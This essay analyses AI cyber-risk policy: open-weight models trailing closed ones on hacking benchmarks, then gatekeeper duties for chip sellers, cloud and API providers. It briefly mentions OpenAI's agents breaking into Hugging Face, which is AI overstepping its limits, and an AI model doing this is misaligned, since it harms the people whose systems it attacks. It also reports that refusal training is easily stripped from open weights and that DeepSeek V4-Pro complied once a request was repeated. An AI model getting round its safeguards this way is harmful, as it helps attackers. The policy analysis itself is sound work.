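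The lag is short even though the open models use much less training compute. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about eleven times as many. It calls the GPT-5 figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide difference. Kimi K2.5's training compute is under the EU's threshold and far below California's. A rule that relies on compute can cover the closed model that first has a dangerous ability and miss the open one that spreads it six months later.

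### How much time this buys

If a government or developer holds back a dangerous ability in a closed model, criminals may get the same ability from an open model a few months later. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of six or seven months would mean an equally capable open hacking model in March or April 2027. That date is only an extrapolation, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

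Some evidence suggests that jump is harder to copy. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart. In one benchmark, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

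Chip controls probably lengthen the lag between closed and open models somewhat, because the leading open models come from Chinese developers that are short of chips. Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI once open-weight releases have spread AI capabilities around the world. A company with early access to a strong closed model can use the extra time to look for flaws in its own software and fix them before an equally strong open model is available.

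Fixing a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the open successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. A few months' lead for defenders is therefore worth less if attackers can use the published fixes to find the flaws.

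### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders check claims they would otherwise have to trust. Only Anthropic has the logs behind its report on the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, but anyone with a large enough server can repeat AISI's tests of GLM-5.2. Researchers can also study a model's inner workings, and AISI says some of its safety research depends on having the weights.

Hospitals and law firms can run an open model on their own machines without sending private records to a provider, and nobody else can change or discontinue their copy. Companies that lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026 would have kept access to an open model.

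Openness also increases competition. AISI estimates that, on tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argues that companies in every sector benefit from lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). An industry letter on Microsoft's site (Microsoft, 2026) argues more broadly that open weights give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others have warned the US government against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia and Microsoft have an obvious interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Microsoft rents out servers.

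Using open models to escape American companies can create a new dependence. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CFG, points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models dominate open-weight use worldwide, so a Europe that adopts them uncritically just changes suppliers. This dependence is milder, because the Chinese government can't switch off a model already downloaded to a server in Berlin. But it can stop the release of the next version, and Alibaba has already released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights.

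### Counting only the added risk

Defenders of open release often argue that regulators should count only the risk a model adds to what people can already do. If a textbook, search engine or older open model would help a criminal just as much, blocking the new model hurts honest users without protecting anyone. This is a sensible test, and many releases would pass it easily.

The effect of an open-weight release depends on how capable the new model is. In the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 added six steps to what an attacker could already do with an open model. Releasing the weights of one of the best closed models would have added eleven or twelve more. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues more generally that the stakes of openness rise as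 models grow more capable.

The answer also depends on what the regulator compares the model with. If it uses the models already public, then once Kimi K3 is released, an open model that reaches step 20 adds only three steps, and the next might add three more. A series of such releases could reach step 28 without any of them looking dangerous. A regulator could instead compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. Eventually every good model would fail that test, including many whose equivalents were already public, and blocking those would achieve little. Comparing with public models seems better for deciding about one release, while the fixed baseline is better for deciding how urgently hospitals and power companies need stronger defenses.

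Neither test measures harm directly. The simulated network had no defenders, and getting further through it doesn't make real attacks proportionally worse. Evidence from real attacks is also hard to interpret. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. This shows that criminals choose open models, but they might have carried out the same attacks with other tools.

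Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Delangue's argument is more convincing for a technology company with a skilled security team than for a small hospital.

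### Testing before release

A regulator's best chance to act is before the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a paid service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI and AISI published their finding that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a whole simulated network attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then published the weights. Neither agency had the power to stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing them.

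Selling access first and publishing later still seems good practice, because the developer can study real misuse while it can still decide not to release the weights. An eleven-day gap is very short, though, and a law could require a longer one for the most capable models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment instead of a simple choice between open and closed. In the United States, the White House's voluntary testing program covers certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones (The Next Web).

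Washington would face legal and practical problems if it went further. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, so any licensing system should include free-speech protections. Just Security objects to export controls on open models because developers would have to check who was downloading them, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse within the United States.

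China may restrict its own developers first. In October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and the draft might also limit the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek announced in December that it might withhold the weights of models at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area unless its own analysis documented a margin of safety. The areas it listed are cybercrime, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

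The companies making these promises assess their own work. An analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno, found published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. If Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their strongest models, the gap between open and closed models could widen quickly, and controls at the other layers would last longer.

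### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests. AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Its testers did not need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, because the model refused only occasionally and complied when they repeated the request.

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so the model never learns it and a user has nothing to unlock. In 2025 experiments on fairly small models, filtering out texts about biological threats made the knowledge much harder to put back through further training, with little loss of general ability. Filtering doesn't stop someone from putting a dangerous document into the prompt and asking the model to explain it. It is also less promising for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

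Other researchers have tried to adjust a finished model's weights so that further training can't remove its safeguards. These methods have a poorer record, because people trying to defeat them have often succeeded with modest effort. The reduced cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro will be a useful test of whether users can restore abilities a developer has removed.

### Hosting sites

Most people download open models from a few websites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. These sites can refuse to host a model, take one down, or require users to identify themselves before downloading. Regulators therefore have only a few firms to deal with, and removing a model from the main sites would probably stop many casual users from getting it.

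Removing an open-weight model from a hosting site wouldn't stop a determined user from getting it. A 500 GB model takes a little over an hour to download on a one-gigabit connection, so by the time a site removes it, thousands of people may have copies that they can share privately or post on a site in another country. Hosting sites also can't monitor how people use a model after downloading it. These sites are more useful for slowing the spread of modified versions, such as copies with the safeguards removed, which often come from little-known accounts.

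Companies that run open models for paying customers are easier to supervise, since they see the requests. Lawfare reports efforts to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table." If those hosts stopped carrying Chinese models, some customers would switch to American ones, and others would download the files and run them privately, where no host would see the requests.

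### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts fewer duties on developers of open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source license, along with its weights and information about its design and use, doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The license has to let people use, modify and share the model freely, so a custom license such as Kimi K3's may not qualify.

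The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Like a closed model, an open model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose that risk and is subject to the same duties.

Someone who changes an open model can become legally responsible for it as a developer. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally apply this only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who removes them and posts the result would normally not count as the modified model's developer.

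A Commission recall order could stop the developer of an open model from distributing it, and European hosting sites might delete it in response, but copies already on private servers would keep working.

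## Making private firms gatekeepers

In many places a bartender breaks the law by serving someone who is already drunk, and investors can sue an accountant who approves false accounts. Lawyers call such parties gatekeepers because they could have prevented someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to help. A know-your-customer rule would make cloud providers gatekeepers, and a duty to cut off hackers would do the same for model API providers.

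The standard theory comes from Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), which asks when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct. Kraakman concentrates on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, unlike whistleblowers, who can only report it. The theory does not cover a developer's own conduct. OpenAI can act as a gatekeeper for customers who use Astra, but when its own agents attack Hugging Face, OpenAI itself needs oversight.

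### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman expects gatekeeping to succeed under four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter it.
- The gatekeeper's private incentives to stop it are missing or inadequate.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

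A doctoral dissertation by the legal scholar Huang explains that direct penalties can fail because some wrongdoers cannot afford a fine and police budgets limit how many the state can catch. A firm that deals with wrongdoers every day may notice misconduct sooner and at lower cost.

Huang summarizes Kraakman's conditions as efficacy, cost and incentive, and says that gatekeepers should already have an incentive to do the job, which saves the state the expense of disciplining them. This reverses the condition on private incentives in the list above. Both versions are partly right, because a legal duty adds little if the firm would stop the misconduct anyway, but is expensive to enforce if it goes completely against the firm's interests. The best candidate is probably a firm that has some reason to act, but not enough to do so without a legal duty.

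Kraakman also distinguishes two kinds of gatekeeper. A "bouncer" turns wrongdoers away, while a "chaperone" monitors a continuing relationship and steps in if something goes wrong. A chip seller is a bouncer because it makes one decision per order and then loses track of the chips. A cloud provider can be both. A model API provider is mostly a chaperone because it knows little about a new customer who signs up with a payment card but sees every request afterwards.

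### How liability can drive out the honest

Hamdani (2003) argues in *Gatekeeper Liability* that when the law makes gatekeepers pay for their clients' wrongdoing, they raise their prices to cover the risk. Because wrongdoers may be willing to pay more than honest clients, the higher prices may drive away honest clients first.

Suppose a provider has 990 honest customers and ten malicious ones, and can't tell them apart. The malicious customers cost it $100,000 each in damages every year, or $1 million in total, so it charges every customer an extra $1,000 a year. If 490 honest customers leave, the remaining 510 customers have to cover the same $1 million, and the charge rises to about $1,960. If another 400 honest customers then leave, it rises to about $9,100. The ten malicious customers stay because their crimes pay for the service.

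Hamdani points out that liability also gives the gatekeeper a reason to monitor its clients. If the provider in the example catches nine of the ten malicious customers before they do any harm, the charge falls to about $100 plus the cost of monitoring. So liability for harm works best where the firm can tell good customers from bad ones. A chip seller has little way to do this once the chips have left its warehouse. An API provider can read requests, but its honest customers can easily switch to an open model that carries no such charge.

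### Firms between the regulator and the customer

Political scientists describe much the same arrangement more broadly. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary to the usual pair of regulator and target. The intermediary might be an auditor, a certification company or a campaign group, and it need not face liability. Regulators use intermediaries for their ability to work in the field, their expertise, their independence and their legitimacy among the people they check.

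Cloud providers have plenty of the first two. Their independence is doubtful because the customers they would check also pay them. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal warn that a target who pays can shop around for a lenient intermediary. They add that an intermediary can also capture the regulator, since it understands the subject better and can recommend rules that suit itself. Interconnected, a technology blog, raised this concern in 2023, when the White House was considering customer reporting by cloud companies. It noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea and that compliance duties tend to protect large companies from new competitors, but it still supported the duties.

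A regulator can also dominate the intermediary, and customers may then hide things from it that they would otherwise have discussed with its engineers.

### The three layers against the conditions

| Condition | Chip sellers | Cloud providers | Model API providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties on wrongdoers are not enough | True of smugglers and buyers abroad | True of shell companies and foreign customers, less so of well-known developers | True of foreign hackers, less so of local fraudsters |
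| Private incentives are too weak | A resold chip is still a sale | The customers to question are often the largest | Providers already want to stop copying and bad publicity, but not every kind of misuse |
| Wrongdoers can't go elsewhere | Few makers, but many resellers | Depends on whether every large provider checks | True only of abilities that open models lack |
| Detection costs are reasonable | Low for the first buyer, high after that | Low for large rentals, since billing records already exist | Low per request, but with a cost in privacy |

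The condition about penalties gives a reason to treat famous developers differently from unknown customers. The US government knows where OpenAI is, and OpenAI can pay a fine, so a regulator can put duties on it directly. A cloud provider is more useful as a gatekeeper against a customer that hides behind a shell company or operates from a country whose courts won't cooperate.

For cloud providers, the most important question is probably whether wrongdoers can find one that doesn't check. Suppose twenty companies can host a large training run, and each one's checks independently catch a false identity 90% of the time. A customer using a false identity who applies to all twenty has an 88% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.9^20). With five providers, the chance is 41%. If the providers share the names of customers they have refused, and recognize them when they apply again, the chance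 falls to 10%. Good checks at each company therefore achieve much less than they seem to, and sharing refusals may do more than improving the checks.

If one large provider does no checks, everyone else's checks become nearly useless. The November 2026 rule addresses this by making one gatekeeper, the chip seller, supervise another. The weak point for model API providers is open-weight models, which a banned customer can run without going through any gatekeeper.

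Having several gatekeepers may also leave gaps, because each one relies on the others. In securities deals, lawyers, investment banks and accountants all check the same client, and Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* (2010) criticizes earlier theory for treating a gatekeeper as if it acted alone. A server maker may assume that Nvidia has approved the buyer, Nvidia may assume that the buyer checks its tenants, and the buyer may assume that a tenant with a large American investor is respectable. A rule that makes one firm responsible for verifying each fact can reduce this problem.

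### Evidence from banks

Banking is the longest-running large-scale test of gatekeeping. The US Bank Secrecy Act dates from 1970, and banks in most countries must now identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

The direct costs are bearable. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated in 2020 that eleven banks it studied had each spent between $14,000 and $21 million on compliance in 2018. This was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. The heavier burden on small banks supports limiting customer checks to large cloud providers.

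The benefits are harder to measure. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered money, probably around 0.2%, but the seizure rate doesn't measure how much crime banks' checks prevent. The GAO estimated that 72% of investigators at six federal agencies had used banks' reports between 2015 and 2018. So the system seems useful for solving crimes that the authorities already know about, but much less useful for stopping the flow of money. That is discouraging for AI oversight, where a regulator mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe and has less need for a record of how it happened.

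Many of the suspicious activity reports that banks file are of little use. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their activity in 2017. Their systems produced about 16 million alerts, from which they filed 640,000 reports. The median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4% of its reports. Banks have an interest in making the rules look wasteful, and an investigator may use a report without calling the bank, so 4% understates the share that were useful.

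In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts explains how this happens. A bank faces a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but pays little for reporting an innocent one. Suppose a report costs $1,000 to prepare and the fine for missing a criminal transaction is $10 million. The bank should then report any transaction with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being criminal. If the government raises the fine to $100 million, the cutoff drops to 1 in 100,000. The government receives more reports but learns less from each, and it would learn nothing from a bank that reported every transaction. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. With the original fine, a fee that raised the bank's cost per report to $100,000 would move the cutoff to 1 in 100.

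Excessive reporting mostly wastes investigators' time, while excessive refusal harms customers directly. Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year from a money-transfer business and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the business will lead to a $50 million penalty. The expected penalty of $50,000 exceeds that revenue, so the bank closes the account. In what bankers call de-risking, it does the same to every similar business, although 999 out of 1,000 are innocent.

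There is good evidence that banks acting as gatekeepers drop customers they consider risky. A GAO survey of banks near the US border with Mexico estimated that about 80% had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. In 2013 Barclays, a British bank, told some 250 money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order against Barclays that November, but a smaller firm might not have been able to afford the lawyers.

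### Where the comparison with banks fails

A money launderer needs banks repeatedly, and a bank can freeze the money. A cloud provider has no similar chance to intervene once a customer has finished training a model and copied the weights.

Banks also process huge numbers of payments and learn from thousands of convictions which patterns matter. Nobody has a comparable collection of confirmed cases in which a customer secretly trained a dangerous model, so cloud providers will largely be guessing for years about which training runs are suspicious. Interconnected suggests that a previously unknown customer that starts using AI chips should trigger an automatic report. Applying this rule to every startup with a few chips would produce the flood of reports that Takáts describes.

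Banks also have legal support that AI companies lack. U.S. law protects banks from customers' lawsuits over the reports they file. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. No equivalent exists for computing power, so a cloud provider in a country without rules risks much less than a bank there would.

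Some differences from banking make gatekeeping easier in AI. Interconnected contrasts more than 4,000 American banks with a handful of important cloud companies, several of which already help banks meet compliance requirements. A $90 million training run is also much harder to hide among ordinary business than a $9,000 cash deposit.

### Four kinds of duty

| Duty | Example | What it tempts the firm to do |
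|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Store customers' identity papers and billing records for five years | Store everything and read nothing |
| Report | Tell the government about a rental above a threshold, or one that looks suspicious | Report too much, if the penalty for silence is high |
| Refuse service | Turn away customers on a government list | Drop whole groups that might contain a forbidden customer |
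| Pay for harm | Compensate the victims of a customer's cyberattack | Monitor closely, or raise prices and avoid learning too much |

Keeping records harms honest customers least, because nobody needs to look at the records until there is a reason to. The records let investigators reconstruct what happened, as bank records do, but they don't prevent misuse by themselves.

A reporting duty can depend on a number or on the firm's judgment. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which requires no judgment and gives them no reason to over-report. They must also report anything suspicious, and fear of fines leads them to report too much. A rule requiring cloud providers to report every rental above a compute threshold would work like the cash rule. It would miss customers who deliberately stay under the threshold, but the government could rely on every company applying the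 same standard.

A duty to refuse service is clearest when the government names the customers. If the firm has to work out who is dangerous, it loses only a customer's profit by refusing an innocent one but risks a large penalty by accepting a guilty one. If the firm only has to report customers, officials make that decision and can consider intelligence the firm doesn't have, but the customer's training run continues while they decide.

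Liability for harm lets the firm choose its own methods, which is useful when the regulator doesn't know which methods work. But a firm can't pay more than it is worth. If a cloud provider worth $500 million could help cause $10 billion of damage, it would take precautions as if the damage were only $500 million. Victims would also have to prove which provider's chips or model the attacker used, and they usually can't.

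Tuch's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) notes that gatekeepers may put their effort into escaping liability instead of preventing wrongdoing. If the law punishes a firm only for ignoring what it knew, the firm has an incentive to know little. Cunningham argues that legal threats discourage gatekeepers from looking for fraud and proposes rewarding those who find it. A government could, for example, pay a cloud provider for a report that led to a confirmed violation. Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* takes nearly the opposite approach and would make gatekeepers strictly liable, however careful they had been. A gatekeeper could agree in advance to cover only a percentage of the damages, subject to a legal minimum. For AI, this might keep insurance affordable while giving the firm some stake in its customers' behavior.

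Whether a firm is held responsible can depend more on its legal duties than on what its customers did. Huang compares HSBC, which paid a fine of about $85 million for poor monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing, with Google, which the US Supreme Court declined in 2023 to hold responsible for terrorists' use of YouTube. Both earned money from their customers' activity, but only HSBC had a duty to monitor it. Model API providers are currently closer to Google's position. Spier and Van Loo, in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, say that courts and legislatures feared liability would slow innovation and assumed that internet platforms had enough reasons of their own to police their users. They doubt that the economics supports the platforms' immunity. The assumption deserves the same doubt for AI models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop rivals copying Claude, but less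 reason to spend money on catching a paying customer who writes fraudulent emails.

### Nvidia and its customers' customers

Before the November 2026 rule, Nvidia started limiting who its customers could serve. The *Financial Times* reported that during the summer of 2026, Nvidia's sales staff told cloud providers around the world that at least 51% of their business under new contracts had to come from non-Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* notes that no official document seems to contain the policy. In November, CNBC reported that Nvidia was refusing to sell to companies that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. According to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*, CNBC's sources were two people familiar with private communications, and Nvidia didn't respond to the network.

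Nvidia had a legal reason to act early. According to NDTV Profit, it had been warning buyers that the Remote Access Security Act, if Congress passed it, could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action. Publicly, however, the company said in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that US policy encouraged every cloud "to win business everywhere they can."

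The reports also differ on what Nvidia counts. TechRadar describes the 51% as a share of revenue, Tom's Hardware as a share of services, and CNBC as a share of GPUs. These measures can give opposite answers. If a provider rents 600 old GPUs to a Chinese company at $1 an hour each and 400 new ones to an Indian company at $3 an hour each, the Chinese company accounts for 60% of the GPUs but only a third of the revenue.

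However the share is measured, limiting it is a strange way to control computing power. A provider with 1,000 chips that rents 600 to Chinese firms is over the limit, but it can comply by buying another 225 chips for other customers, which would also increase Nvidia's sales. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has a deal to rent 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia from Oracle. That many chips could train a frontier model, but Oracle is so large that they are probably well under half its total. The policy would stop a small provider from depending on Chinese customers, but it wouldn't limit how much computing power any of those customers could rent. The government's rule is much better targeted because it counts the computing power that a restricted company gets.

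Nvidia has also gained ongoing monitoring of some buyers. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia cut its list of authorized Asian buyers by more than half and now requires providers in Southeast Asia to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking if they want to become official cloud partners. In Kraakman's terms, this contractual requirement turns Nvidia from a bouncer into a chaperone.

Sellers became even stricter after the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule took effect on November 19. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* relays a CNBC report that Nvidia sellers were refusing any provider that rented even one GPU to a Chinese firm. The rule allows small rentals without a license, so these sellers are behaving like the banks that closed every money-transfer account. A Chinese startup that rents twenty chips to analyze medical images may lose access to them.

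The data centers lose as well. One Singapore-based provider told the *Financial Times* that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. Leon also reports that the rental price of B300 chips fell about 7% in a month, as Asian providers offered their servers to American buyers. This suggests the sellers' refusals removed real demand from that market, although the new license requirements began at the same time and could explain some of the fall.

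### Privacy, due process and private power

Gatekeeper duties make companies monitor people on the government's behalf. This is most intrusive at the API layer, where providers have to read conversations. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, argues that older ideas of gatekeeping don't fit the internet well, because gatekeeping there mainly concerns the flow of information. API providers also control what people can learn when their chatbots refuse to explain, for example, how a virus spreads, and an overly cautious company may refuse a nursing student as well as a terrorist.

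American law on images of child sexual abuse offers a partial model for API providers. Online services must report such material when they find it but don't have to search for it, partly because a service that searches on government orders may count as an agent of the state under the constitutional limits on searches. Many services search voluntarily, and together they send millions of reports a year. A similar rule could require API providers to report clear evidence of a planned mass-casualty attack without making them read everything. But providers could stop looking, so the rule would work only as long as they had other reasons to look.

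Gatekeeping can also harm customers who did nothing wrong. American law bars banks from telling customers that they have reported a transaction, and a customer who loses an account may never learn why. Written reasons and an appeal would help, as they would have in the Fable 5 case, but criminals would learn from the reasons how to avoid detection. Under a fair compromise, a provider could suspend a large customer at once but would tell it the category of concern within a few days, and someone outside the provider would review the decision. Officials could ask a judge to delay this notice during an investigation.

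A firm also needs a reason to be accurate. Huang's dissertation has a chapter on homeowners who protect themselves with guard dogs or traps and sometimes injure innocent visitors. Making them liable for those injuries leads them to choose more accurate precautions, though liability alone doesn't stop them from taking too many. By the same logic, a cloud provider that wrongly cuts off an honest customer could owe compensation for the lost work. Too much compensation would make providers afraid to suspend anyone, so lawmakers would have to set it well below the penalty for knowingly serving a forbidden customer.

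The most difficult objection is that gatekeeping can give private firms unaccountable power. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) describes how regulators increasingly make large firms write inspection rights into their contracts and punish business partners who break the rules. He sees this as a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that poor design would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority." Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers fits that description closely. Nobody voted for it or published it, and a data center operator in Thailand who disagrees with it can appeal only to Nvidia.

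However, keeping private firms out of enforcement wouldn't remove this power. Nvidia could choose its buyers, and Anthropic its customers, before any government asked them to. A written law can limit that choice as well as direct it. It could protect providers from punishment for serving customers below a published threshold if they made the required checks, and require chip sellers to give a reason for demanding stricter limits than the law does. The government would then have to defend the threshold in public, and a refused customer would know which rule to challenge.
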